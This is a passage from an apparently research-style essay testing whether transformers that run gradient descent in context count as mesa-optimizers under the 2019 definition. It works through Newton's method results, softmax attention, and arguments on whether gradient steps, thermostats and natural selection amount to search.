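Even when the layer converges to gradient descent, it may be bad at the task. When the first item comes from a normal distribution, the prediction recovers on average only a fifth of each number in the true next item, however long the sequence. The matrices in this study never change the size of a number, so a number that starts out large stays large. The learned step multiplies the right answer by the square of that size and by a constant set during training. No single constant suits every size, and the best compromise is far too small for most of them. If the first item has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, one constant is enough and the predictions become exact. Poor performance wouldn't disqualify the layer as a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, but it shows that a network can learn gradient descent without learning the task.

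### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

The strongest challenge to the gradient descent account of deeper transformers came from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They argued that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For linear regression, the exact solution requires the inverse of a matrix S, built from the inputs. The version they studied improves an estimate M of that inverse by repeating

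new M = 2M − MSM

In the example with two data points, S is 1² + 2² = 5. The best weight is the inverse of S, 1/5, times 10 (the sum of each input times its target), which is 2. If M starts at 0.1, the implied weight starts at 1 and rises to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992 over three rounds. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from a weight of zero, needs 20 steps to get that close. A learning rate of 0.4 would reach the answer in one step in this one-parameter case, but with many parameters and uneven curvature, no single learning rate suits every direction.

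Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, with softmax, on problems with 20 numbers per input and up to 40 examples. To get predictions from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output stage for every layer. The predictions improved from layer to layer, as they would with any step-by-step method. In the middle of the network, each layer improved them about as much as three rounds of Newton's method would. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

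Raising the condition number to 100 made the problems harder for gradient descent, which then needed about 2,000 steps, whereas Newton's method needed 21 rounds. The transformer still matched the performance of Newton's method. Twelve layers that each took one plain gradient step couldn't have done this. A fixed preconditioner wouldn't have helped either, because the steep directions were different in every prompt.

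This is strong evidence that these networks don't run plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence that they run Newton's method in particular. Another fast method, BFGS, matched the layers in a similar way, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. They also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. GD++ already uses the prompt's inputs to correct for curvature, so the two explanations are closer than the paper titles suggest. Neither GD++ nor Newton's method is the plain procedure in premise 4, so anyone who wants to extend the parity argument to deep transformers has to say how much the inner procedure may differ from SGD before the comparison fails.

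### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have narrowed down where the gradient descent account holds. One question is whether softmax attention can take a gradient step. In the two-point example, a softmax head would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, then output a weighted average of the targets, about 3.9, instead of the correct answer, 6. The 2022 paper found that a single softmax head couldn't match gradient descent, but two heads came much closer because one could cancel the distortion in the other.

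He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, showed that training reliably produces this arrangement from random starting weights. The heads of a one-layer network split into a positive group and a negative group. Each head keeps its scores small, where softmax is nearly linear, and the difference between the groups approximates a gradient step. In effect, this step, which the paper calls "debiased", uses each score minus the average score. A network with only one head learns kernel smoothing instead and predicts less accurately. The softmax networks also worked on prompts longer than those used in training, which linear attention can't do without an explicit correction for length.

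Transformers can also take gradient steps on losses other than squared error. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the approach to logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes. In normalized gradient descent, the gradient sets the direction of each step but not its length.

The evidence has become less favourable for deep softmax networks. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) judged them by the standards of numerical analysis, which require an algorithm to become as precise as the computer allows and to work on any problem of the right form. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on regression problems that have exact solutions. The average squared error stalled at around 10⁻⁸, with almost no gain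 between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent kept improving until its error was almost a million times smaller.

An error of 10⁻⁸ is so small that training does little to reduce it further, so the stall alone doesn't rule out an approximate version of gradient descent. The second test is stronger evidence against it. When the targets were ten times larger than in training, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 10⁸. A fixed number of gradient steps from zero would multiply its predictions by ten along with the targets, so its squared error would rise by a factor of only 100. The same is true of Newton's method. What the transformer had learned resembled these algorithms only on the kind of data it was trained on.

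Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent needs and which a single softmax layer can't do exactly. Linear attention can, and with a special training recipe they got a three-layer linear attention network to carry out a gradient step with close to the maximum precision. But they trained it directly to output the result of that step. Their experiment therefore shows that the network can learn gradient descent when trained on it directly, but doesn't show that it would learn it while learning to solve regression problems.

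Two papers from 2026 suggest that small transformers sometimes find a solution other than gradient descent. With one weight and no constant term, the least-squares weight is the sum of each input times its target, divided by the sum of the squared inputs. For the two-point example this gives 10/5 = 2, and so the correct answer of 6, with no steps. Attention alone can't divide, but most transformers also contain layer normalization, which divides a list of numbers by their spread. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a small transformer that outputs the least-squares answer, but the trained network also used some further mechanism. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gives a formula-based construction that relies on layer normalization, and its trained network did use the construction.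 The experimenters had trained that network to output the least-squares answer, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

Both papers call the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". That is too pessimistic about a single linear layer, where the trained weights, the averaging test and the proofs all agree. It is fairer for deeper networks that can divide. Both papers also acknowledge that their networks may have been too shallow to perform enough gradient steps, so a larger network might have learned differently. But a network that computes its answer directly from the exact formula doesn't follow a gradient, so the parity argument doesn't apply to it.

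## Does a gradient descent step compare options?

A critic can accept that a trained linear attention layer runs gradient descent but still deny that it is a mesa-optimizer, by arguing that gradient descent fails the search criterion both in training and in context.

This works only if searching involves comparing options, that is, scoring two or more candidates and keeping or preferring one because of its score.

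### What a step uses

In the two-example problem, which pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the gradient at w = 0 is −5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.5. The step calculates this new weight from the current weight, the data and the learning rate, and it makes predictions only with the current weight. It doesn't score 0.5, compare it with another candidate or include a check that could reject it.

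A gradient descent step doesn't need the old weight's score either. Training programs usually compute the loss, because the software derives the gradient from it and developers use it to monitor training, but the update itself uses only the gradient.

Suppose someone changed the loss at w = 0.5 to a million but left it unchanged near 0. The gradient at 0 would still be −5, so gradient descent would still move to 0.5. It would make the same move if the loss at 0.5 were zero. A procedure that compared 0 with 0.5 would treat these two cases differently.

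Sutherland (2024), in *Optimization*, a set of lecture notes, describes the step in a way that seems to count against this. The new weight is the lowest point of a simple curve that approximates the loss near the current weight. In the example, the curve is

5 − 5w + w²/(2η)

which for η = 0.1 is lowest at w = 0.5. In a sense, then, the step picks the best of all possible weights according to the approximation. But it gets there by a formula, in the way that a schoolchild can find the bottom of a parabola without plotting any points. It also never checks the approximation against the real loss. With a learning rate of 1, the curve is lowest at w = 5, where its value is −7.5. A loss made of squared errors can't be negative, and the actual loss at 5 is 11.25.

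### A step that raises the loss

With a learning rate of 1, w jumps from 0 to 5, past the correct weight of 2. The model now predicts 5 and 10 for targets of 2 and 4, so the errors are 3 and 6, and the loss rises from 5 to (9 + 36)/4 = 11.25. Comparing the losses at 0 and 5 would be enough to reject this step, but plain gradient descent doesn't make that comparison. It keeps the new weight and computes the next gradient from there. The second step takes w to −2.5 and the loss to about 25, and the third takes w to 8.75 and the loss to about 57.

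A supporter of the parity argument might reply that nobody should use a learning rate of 1 here. That is true, and there is a theorem about which learning rates are safe. Sutherland proves a result called the descent lemma. If the curvature of the loss is at most β, then any learning rate below 2/β makes the loss fall at every step, unless the gradient is already zero. The fall is at least

η(1 − ηβ/2) × (size of the gradient)²

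In the example the curvature is 2.5 everywhere, so the limit is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.8, w would alternate between 0 and 4 forever and the loss would stay at 5. With 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.875 × 25 = 2.1875, which is the fall from 5 to 2.8125.

The lemma explains why gradient descent usually works without comparing anything. If the steps are short enough, there is no need to check them. But whoever chose the learning rate is responsible for making them short enough, because the procedure runs the same instructions at a rate of 0.1 as at 1 and adopts the result in both cases.

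In real training, the curvature can reach 2/η, where the lemma stops guaranteeing that a step will lower the loss. Sutherland cites experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the curvature typically rose to about 2/η during training, then hovered there.

Random batches don't introduce a comparison either. If SGD draws only the first example, the gradient is −2 and w moves to 0.2. If it draws only the second, the gradient is −8 and w moves to 0.8. SGD could have taken either step, but it computes only the one for the batch it drew, so it never compares the two to keep the better one.

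### Methods that do score candidates

Several other methods can solve the same problem, and most do compare options. In the table, each method starts at w = 0, except grid search, which doesn't need a starting point. The loss for each weight is in brackets.

| Method | Weights it scores | Weight it moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | none | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 1 | none | 5 |
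| Grid search, whole numbers from 0 to 5 | 0 (5), 1 (1.25), 2 (0), 3 (1.25), 4 (5), 5 (11.25) | 2 |
| Random hill-climbing, first proposal 0.7 | 0 (5), 0.7 (2.11) | 0.7 |
| Evolution strategy, learning rate 0.1 | −0.5 (7.81), 0.5 (2.81) | 0.5 |
| Backtracking line search, first learning rate 1 | 0 (5), 5 (11.25), 2.5 (0.31) | 2.5 |

Grid search is the plainest case, since it scores every candidate on a list and returns the best.

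Random hill-climbing proposes a small random change and keeps it only if the loss falls. If it next proposed moving from 0.7 back to 0.3, the loss would rise to 3.61, so it would stay at 0.7. Hubinger and colleagues describe gradient descent as a kind of local hill-climbing, but that description fits random hill-climbing better.

Evolution strategies score randomly altered copies of the current weights. Some versions keep the best copy and discard the rest. The version in the table tries two opposite changes and uses the difference between their scores to decide which way to move and how far. Here the difference is 2.8125 − 7.8125 = −5. Dividing it by the distance between the two copies, which is 1, gives −5, which in this case equals the gradient. So this method and gradient descent both move from 0 to 0.5, although only the evolution strategy scores any candidates. Under the second premise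 of the parity argument, classification depends on the algorithm rather than the result, so the argument's supporters can't object if a critic classifies the two methods differently.

The same evolution strategy with a learning rate of 1 would also jump to 5, because it scores the altered copies and not the point it moves to. Overshooting therefore proves only that a method doesn't test a move before adopting it, and such a method may still score candidates. To see that gradient descent has no candidates, one has to read the algorithm.

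Backtracking line search adds such a test to gradient descent. It first tries a learning rate of 1, which would raise the loss to 11.25, so it rejects that step. It then halves the learning rate, which gives a weight of 2.5 and a loss of 0.3125, and accepts. Standard versions require the loss to fall by some minimum amount. Sutherland says a backtracking scheme is often better in practice than a fixed learning rate.

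If backtracking started from a learning rate of 0.1 in this example, it would accept every proposal and pass through the same weights as plain gradient descent. The critic would still have to say that only the backtracking run involves search, because of a test that never changed the outcome. That is odd, but it follows from defining optimizers by their algorithms, which was a deliberate choice in the 2019 definition.

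### Does a whole run compare options?

Perhaps it makes more sense to look at the whole training run than at a single step. Training passes through many settings of the weights, which could be the candidates.

The blog post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* takes a similar view. It defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one, which is close to the critic's definition. Yet it calls gradient descent a central example of search, alongside A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Its author explains in the comments that on realistic problems both algorithms typically evaluate the objective on millions of candidates before returning an answer.

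The definition fits A* well, because A* keeps a list of partial routes, estimates the total length of each, and extends the most promising one. Gradient descent keeps no such list. It computes a gradient at its current point and moves to the next, whether that point is better or worse. If it returns the point where it stops, it also doesn't meet the definition's requirement to return "the best one".

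Sutherland lists several options for what a training run can return: the last weights, the average of all the weights, the weights with the lowest loss, or the weights that did best on a separate validation set. In the run with a learning rate of 1, the weights were 0, 5, −2.5 and 8.75. Returning the last would give 8.75, and returning the one with the lowest loss would give 0, where the run started. The average is about 2.8, and its loss of about 0.83 is lower than that of any of the four, but taking an average doesn't involve scoring anything. Only the options that pick the best weights, by loss or by validation performance, compare candidates.

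Developers often do compare options in this way. They save copies of a network during training and keep the one that does best on validation data, or they try several learning rates and keep the one that worked. So the whole process of producing a network may well meet the search criterion, even in the critic's sense.

These comparisons do little to support the parity argument because they happen outside gradient descent, when a program or a person chooses between its results. The hand-built transformer has no equivalent, because each layer passes its result to the next and the network outputs the last one. A supporter who uses these outside comparisons to show that training is a search has identified a difference between training and the forward pass, which the parity argument needs to avoid.

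*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also treats search as a matter of degree, which creates a similar difficulty. In the comments, its author imagines a network that performs five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then chooses an action. The author wouldn't call this very "search-like", because the five steps would do only a tiny part of the optimizing, and most of it would come from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. By that standard, a training run with a million steps could be a search even if a transformer with a few layers was barely one.

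### The same step inside a transformer

The hand-built attention layer can overshoot too. Its fourth weight matrix includes the learning rate, multiplying by 0.05 when the rate is 0.1 and by 0.5 when it is 1. At a learning rate of 1, the layer predicts 15 instead of 6 for an input of 3. It also lowers the two targets from 2 and 4 to −3 and −6, and the next layer starts from those values. The network has no mechanism for detecting whether the errors have grown or for restoring the old targets.

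An attention layer scores every example and gives more weight to those with higher scores, but this doesn't amount to comparing options, because the examples are the data that the model has to fit rather than rival models or answers. The scores measure how closely each example's input resembles the test input, and contain no information about how good the prediction is.

The trained layer behaves the same way. It diverged when von Oswald and colleagues applied it repeatedly without shrinking its updates, which wouldn't have happened if it rejected harmful updates.

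That result is about one linear layer. A larger network could in principle learn to produce several estimates, measure how well each fits the examples in the prompt, and use the best. A critic whose test for search is whether a system compares options would have to accept that this network searches. But the network would be doing more than plain gradient descent, so the case for calling it a mesa-optimizer wouldn't depend on parity with SGD.

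### Where the objection comes from

The idea that gradient descent isn't search came up early, in an online discussion of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. One commenter doubted that a system needs search to perform well on realistic tasks. Another answered that machine learning itself seems hard to do without search. The first replied that humans and systems produced by meta-learning learn reasonably well without it, depending on how loosely one defines "search", and that even standard learning algorithms, as opposed to the models they produce, don't seem like search.

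So one commenter doubted that search happens at either level, but didn't say that standard learning algorithms aren't optimizers. The commenter thought these algorithms fit well enough into the account of mesa-optimization because they have a clearly defined objective and are more than a collection of rules of thumb. This gives more weight to the 2019 definition's explicit-objective criterion than to its search criterion.

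The second commenter granted that it was arguable whether following a gradient counts as search in supervised learning, where every example comes with a right answer. But the commenter said that exploration in reinforcement learning must surely count, since the system tries actions and receives rewards without being told which action was correct.

The first commenter agreed about sparse rewards but doubted that pure reinforcement learning of this kind would get very far. The commenter thought that with demonstrations or very frequent rewards, the process looked more like following someone's instructions.

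The rejoinder is more convincing about demonstrations than about dense rewards. Suppose a system is learning to leave a maze. If the only reward is at the exit, the system has to wander until it gets there by luck, and training then makes the moves that led there more likely. If it gets a small reward whenever it moves closer, it needs far less luck, but training still compares the moves it has tried, favouring those that earned more. A demonstration supplies the right move in advance, so the system doesn't have to try anything.

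Even in reinforcement learning, though, the algorithm tries out different actions, such as moves in the maze, rather than different weights. It then typically uses the rewards to compute a gradient and updates the weights with an ordinary step. The exception doesn't apply to the small transformers in the parity argument, because their training data and prompts both contain right answers. It matters more for large language models, which developers often train further by sampling several answers to a question and reinforcing the better ones.

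The 2026 blog post *Optimisation* distinguishes two ways in which something can become good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, as when a hacker works out how to get into a secure system. Or selection may have shaped its behaviour, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics. The post classes gradient descent on Atari games as selection.

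One commenter on *Optimisation* questioned whether gradient descent belongs with the other examples of selection, which all involve a population whose members vary. Something culls the population, the survivors have more of some quality, and the process repeats. The commenter wrote that gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really", at least not in any straightforward way. The commenter added that the difference might have practical consequences, citing research in which a language model trained with evolution strategies behaved differently from one trained with gradient descent.

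The comment describes gradient descent accurately, but the post's example complicates the criticism. Learning to play Atari games normally means reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and training favours the more successful ones. The post would have been easier to criticise if its example had been an image classifier. The commenter was also asking whether gradient descent resembles natural selection, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it meets the 2019 definition. A process can search through options one at a time without having a population, as random hill-climbing does.

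### The argument applied to both levels

None of these commenters gives the whole argument against parity. The following version is a reconstruction, which combines their remarks with the 2019 definition:

1. A process meets the search criterion only if it compares options.
2. A gradient step calculates new parameters from the current parameters, the data and the gradient. It doesn't score any alternative and can't reject its own result.
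3. Repeating the step doesn't add a comparison unless something else chooses between the results.
4. So plain gradient descent, including SGD, doesn't meet the search criterion.
5. In-context gradient descent is the same procedure inside a forward pass, so it doesn't meet the criterion either.
6. Therefore SGD isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition, and running gradient descent doesn't make a transformer a mesa-optimizer.

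The fifth step, that location makes no difference, is part of the parity argument, so its supporters can hardly object to it. The sixth step leaves open whether a transformer might be a mesa-optimizer for another reason, such as running a search elsewhere in its layers.

The second and third steps are correct, as the update rule shows, and the example with a learning rate of 1 illustrates their consequences. The first step is a claim about what a word means, and the conclusion depends on it.

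### Does "search" require comparison?

The first step has some support. Hubinger and colleagues describe planning algorithms as picking out good plans, and on AXRP Hubinger described search as looking over a space of things and selecting by some criterion. When Hubinger and colleagues argue that some tasks call for optimization at run time, their main examples are chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of the time used tree search. A tree search tries possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and prefers the moves with better scores.

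But none of this requires search to work by comparison. People can look for a house by following directions to it, without inspecting any other houses. Other passages suggest a looser sense. Hubinger and colleagues treat "search" and "optimization" as interchangeable when they argue that search copes well with varied environments. They also count learning algorithms as searching, so they probably had a broader idea in mind, or hadn't considered the question.

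A strict comparison test also gives some surprising results. In another online discussion, a commenter argued that a network that had learned to choose between images for a reward need not be doing mesa-optimization, because it need not consider possible actions. It might just follow a simple rule, such as choosing the image that had recently led to the highest reward 90% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Yet this rule compares the images' past rewards and prefers the highest, so it comes closer to passing the test than gradient descent does, even though few people would consider it the more impressive optimizer.

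This doesn't refute the critic, who can say that a definition can have surprising consequences. But the critic is then relying on a strict reading of a definition whose accompanying examples of optimizers include learning algorithms. Someone who gives more weight to the examples can agree with every claim about how a gradient step works and still call it search, provided the word has a reasonable sense that doesn't require comparing options.

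## Can following a gradient count as search anyway?

Someone who wants to keep counting SGD as an optimizer needs a sense of "search" that doesn't require comparing options. To be useful, that sense must include gradient descent for some reason other than that Hubinger and colleagues say it counts. It must also exclude some computations, because if every computation were a search, calling a network a mesa-optimizer would be uninformative.

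### Each step solves a small minimization problem

The best case for gradient descent starts from Sutherland's parabola. *Amortized Proximal Optimization* (2022) gives the version for any number of parameters. If g is the gradient at the current weights w, then the new weights are the v that minimizes

L(w) + g · (v − w) + (1/2η) × ‖v − w‖²

The first two terms predict the loss at v by extending its slope at w in a straight line. The third term penalizes distance from w. Without it, the prediction would keep falling and the best step would be infinitely long. Setting the derivative to zero gives g + (v − w)/η = 0, so v = w − ηg, which is the gradient descent update.

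In the two-example problem, with a learning rate of 0.1, the expression is 5 − 5v + 5v². It equals 3.8 at v = 0.4 and at v = 0.6, and its minimum is 3.75 at v = 0.5, so by this measure the weight that gradient descent moves to is the best one. At a learning rate of 0.4, the penalty is 1.25v², so the expression equals the true loss, 5 − 5v + 1.25v², and the step lands on the weight that minimizes it, 2.

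With more parameters, the step also involves a direction. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) splits the minimization into finding the direction in which the predicted loss falls fastest and then deciding how far to go. Suppose the gradient is (−3, −4). Raising only the first parameter lowers the loss at a rate of 3 per unit of distance, and raising only the second lowers it at a rate of 4. Raising both equally gives a rate of about 4.95, and raising them in the ratio 3 to 4 gives 5, the highest rate of any direction. The two numbers in the gradient are therefore enough to rank infinitely many directions, and gradient descent takes the best one.

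A commenter on *Optimisation* suggested viewing gradient descent as a selection among all possible local steps, based on the slope of the loss. The commenter was replying to the objection that gradient descent has no pool of candidates.

But the ranking depends on how one measures distance. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) lists several methods that differ only in this choice. With the same gradient of (−3, −4), the best direction raises both parameters equally if distance means the largest change to any one parameter, but raises only the second if it means the sum of the absolute changes. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, also warns that the steepest direction is a greedy local choice and may be poor overall. In a long, narrow valley, it can point almost straight across even when the lowest point is far along the valley floor.

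A more basic problem is that gradient descent never works out the rates 3, 4 and 4.95. A price list for apples and pears determines the cost of every basket, but a shopper who uses the list hasn't compared all the baskets. Similarly, the gradient contains enough information to rank the directions, but the algorithm steps in the best direction without ranking the others.

### A thermostat minimizes something too

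If solving a minimization problem were enough for search, every program would count as search. For example, a program that doubles its input x returns the y that minimizes (y − 2x)², and we can write a similar expression for any function. The criterion would exclude only things that don't compute anything, such as a bottle cap.

A supporter of the parity argument can reply that this objective is fake because someone made it up afterwards from the program's answer, whereas in gradient descent the loss comes first and the step is derived from it. This reply is fair, and it excludes the doubling program but not a thermostat.

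Suppose a heating controller has a target of 20°C and closes a quarter of the remaining gap every minute, so a room at 10°C goes to 12.5°C and then to 14.375°C. The controller represents its target, and its rule is exactly gradient descent on half the squared gap, with a learning rate of 0.25. In the two-example problem, w also closes a quarter of its gap at each step, going from 0 to 0.5 to 0.875 on its way to 2. An ordinary on/off thermostat can also be described as minimizing an objective, s × (temperature − 20), where s is 1 for on and 0 for off, though it only checks whether the room is too cold.

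Few people would say that a thermostat searches. A supporter could accept that it does, but then calling some transformers mesa-optimizers would put them in the same class as a thermostat.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski once argued that a reinforcement learning algorithm learned inside a network would be more worrying than a thermostat-like bag of heuristics. A commenter replied that most of the algorithms people use for reinforcement learning already look like a thermostat placed on top of a model, and that Demski was underestimating "deep thermostats". The commenter didn't argue for this likeness at length, but the arithmetic above shows that it can be exact for squared errors. The remark was about how capable a thermostat-like process can be and didn't address whether it searches. But someone who accepts the comparison and thinks thermostats don't search has a reason to doubt that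 training does.

### Selection and control

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer searches *through* a space, and gradient descent does move through one. In the example, it visits weights of 0, 0.5, 0.875 and about 1.16. Perhaps search only requires moving through a space of possibilities guided by an objective, whether or not anything compares the points visited.

The heated room also passes through a series of temperatures, so this doesn't yet separate gradient descent from a thermostat. The difference is that people have to live in the room while it is at 12.5°C, but nobody has to use the network while its weight is 0.5. Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the work of Hubinger and colleagues, treats this as one of several differences between two kinds of optimization.

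A selection process can produce any element of its search space, get feedback on how good that element is, and then try another. Only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, can't go back and try another path, and each move affects which moves are available later. Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering selection and deliberately excluding control.

Demski places SGD "solidly" on the selection side. Its feedback is imperfect, but Demski doesn't think selection requires perfect feedback. A more important reason seems to be that developers care only about the final result. They will run gradient descent for millions of steps before the network does anything interesting, but they would hesitate to run it on a live website, because it can make performance much worse before improving it.

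Demski also considers the objection that a local method can reach only nearby points. Demski replies that every option remains available throughout, but the method limits itself to a short list of small changes. Demski compares this to putting a controller inside a search. Every evaluation uses computing power, so deciding what to evaluate next is a control problem, in which each choice matters.

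This picture fits random hill-climbing well. The rule that proposes changes is the controller, and the test that accepts or rejects them is the selection. Plain gradient descent has the rule but not the test, so removing the controller would leave nothing. The comparison therefore supports calling gradient descent a controller more than it supports calling it a search.

Demski's example of a guided missile also supports the same conclusion. The missile may have a model of the world with a target represented in it, but Demski says that if it plans its path with explicit formulas, it has no goal in the 2019 paper's sense because it doesn't search. The gradient descent update is an explicit formula too. Demski can still distinguish training from the missile's flight by saying that only training is a rehearsal, but that distinction depends on how people use the process, while the 2019 definition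 is supposed to depend on the algorithm.

Readers of *Selection vs Control* disagreed about whether using a formula counts as search. One argued that people search only when they can't do control theory. To heat a jacuzzi from 60°F to 102°F, nobody needs to try different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because leaving it on until the water is warm is already known to be best. The minimization inside a gradient step doesn't require search either, since a formula gives the answer directly. Training takes many steps because the straight-line prediction is reliable only nearby, but no single step involves trying out options.

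Another reader described a program that takes in a bowl-shaped function, differentiates it, and solves for the point where the gradient is zero. The reader called this program an internal optimizer, even though it doesn't try out candidate solutions, and argued from it that optimizers don't have to be iterative. On that view, a gradient step could qualify on its own. So some people who have thought about these definitions don't share the intuition that search requires trial and error.

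By the end of the post, Demski suspects that selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A chess program is a controller if we ask how well it plays a particular game against a human, because every move counts, but it is a selection process if we look at how it examines possible moves. A co-author of the 2019 paper endorsed this idea in the comments and explained that the paper had concentrated on selection because a selector seems more likely to keep pursuing its objective on a very different input, where a controller might stop working. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in that argument and considered the vagueness of all these concepts the biggest reason to doubt whether concerns about mesa-optimizers were legitimate.

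If selection is a kind of analysis, whether gradient descent counts as search depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. This helps the parity argument in one respect, because anyone who analyses training as selection can analyse a forward pass the same way, treating the layers' intermediate results as no more important than a half-trained network. But this dependence on the question undermines the second premise, that the algorithm alone determines whether something is an optimizer.

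### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection plainly involves competing variants. The commenter who described local steps as competing also claimed that natural selection is the same as gradient descent "with a squint". Both work locally in a space with very many dimensions and have little or no foresight. The commenter pointed to their own longer post, which contains a proof.

In the proof, a genome consists of continuous numbers. A parent splits into a perfect copy and a mutant, whose tiny random change is equally likely to point in any direction. The fitter of the two has the better chance of becoming the next parent. Averaged over possible mutations, the change from one parent to the next points exactly in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The post also assumes that fitness never depends on the rest of the population, and it states that none of its assumptions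 is wholly true of real evolution.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for neural networks in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their method, which doesn't need a population, randomly changes all the weights at once and accepts the change with a probability that depends on its effect on the loss. When the changes are very small, the weights follow the gradient with random noise added. If the method accepts only changes that don't raise the loss, it becomes random hill-climbing, and on average it follows the path of normalized gradient descent.

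They tested this on a network with 90 parameters that was learning a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. A network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters gave similar results. The match got worse as the random changes got larger.

Hill-climbing and gradient descent still behave very differently on the two-example problem. Suppose hill-climbing starts at w = 0 and proposes random changes of typical size 0.01. It accepts about half of them and advances by about 0.004 per proposal on average, so it needs around 125 proposals to reach 0.5. Gradient descent gets there in one step. As with the evolution strategy, which also reached 0.5, arriving at the same value doesn't make both methods searches.

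A critic of the longer post thought its result was inevitable. If the mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the gradient could give the average change a direction. The critic asked which optimizer wouldn't be equivalent to gradient descent by that standard. The critic also pointed out that the noise in SGD comes from sampling data, so its structure differs from that of the noise in the post's model. And at realistic mutation sizes, a method that tests its proposals responds to curvature in the loss that a gradient step ignores. The post's author agreed that the proof didn't cover the distribution of the noise but considered this a minor detail.

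Another reply to the *Optimisation* comment brought in the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. In this model, each type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the amount by which the type's fitness exceeds the average. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) explains that, under certain conditions, the equation follows a gradient exactly if distance between populations is measured in a special way. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) states a version for a continuous range of types, without mutation.

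For example, if two equally common types have fitness 1 and 3, the average is 2, so the fitter type's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 and the other's shrinks at the same rate. Average fitness therefore rises at a rate of 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the variance in fitness, in line with a general version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

So a process that involves competition can also follow a gradient, but this doesn't show that every process that follows a gradient involves competition. In the replicator equation, the population shares climb the gradient, and the competing types are all present from the start, each with its own fitness, while a network in training has only one setting of its weights at a time and no other settings competing with it.

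Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and derives natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods from a single equation. In each case, the main part of the change is the slope of performance (the "force") multiplied by a "metric" that rescales movement in different directions. Frank describes the result as optimal in the sense that it maximizes the gain in performance minus a penalty for the distance moved, which is the same penalty formula as before.

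In natural selection, the metric is the amount of variation in the population. If every organism is identical, the variation is zero and selection can't change anything. Gradient descent changes a single set of weights, so it works without variation. Frank derives gradient descent from natural selection by letting the variation shrink towards zero and then replacing the metric with one that doesn't come from a population. For gradient descent, this metric is the learning rate. The two processes do share an equation, but the derivation removes the variants that made natural selection look like a search.

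Frank arranges the methods on a spectrum from purely local ones to those that use a whole population. A method that can't calculate a gradient, Frank writes, has to test each combination of parameters to measure that combination's performance. SGD is somewhere in between because it averages gradients over a batch, though a batch varies only the data and not the weights.

### Search as a matter of degree

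Whether following a gradient counts as search may be a matter of degree. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov holds that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers, and gives a thermostat as the central example of something that isn't a search. The weights that training passes through count as candidates, so a long training run is highly search-like by this measure.

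By that count, SGD could easily qualify as a search even if an attention layer that takes one gradient step didn't. This is consistent because many gradient steps together can be a search even if a single step isn't.

If SGD is an optimizer only because it runs for many steps, though, this weakens the parity argument, because running the same procedure isn't enough to make a network an optimizer. A training run that stopped after one step would be no more of a search than a single layer that performs one step of gradient descent. A supporter could still claim that deeper networks, or networks that apply one layer many times, are somewhat search-like, but that falls far short of making them mesa-optimizers.

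Counting candidates also has the odd result that a badly chosen learning rate makes gradient descent more search-like. In the two-example problem, closing 99% of the gap between 0 and 2 takes 182 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 17 at 0.1, and one at 0.4. Vendrov accepts a similar conclusion, remarking that an infinitely efficient search would be optimal control, because it would never consider a suboptimal action.

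A thermostat that checks the temperature every minute also takes 525,600 readings a year. If each set of weights that gradient descent passes through is a candidate, it isn't obvious why each temperature the room passes through shouldn't count as one too. Vendrov could answer that gradient descent returns a result at the end and a thermostat doesn't. But that answer relies on Demski's distinction between selection and control as well as on the number of candidates.

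Vendrov denied that five gradient steps inside a network would be very search-like because they would do so little of the optimizing, not because there were only five. That may well be true for the billion parameters in Vendrov's example, but it isn't true for small regression problems. In the two-example problem, five steps at a learning rate of 0.1 cut the loss by 94%, from 5 to about 0.28. At a learning rate of 0.4, a single step reaches the minimum. A process can therefore do nearly all of the optimizing while considering hardly any candidates, so anyone who treats search as a matter of degree has to specify which of the two they are measuring.

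### Search as general problem solving

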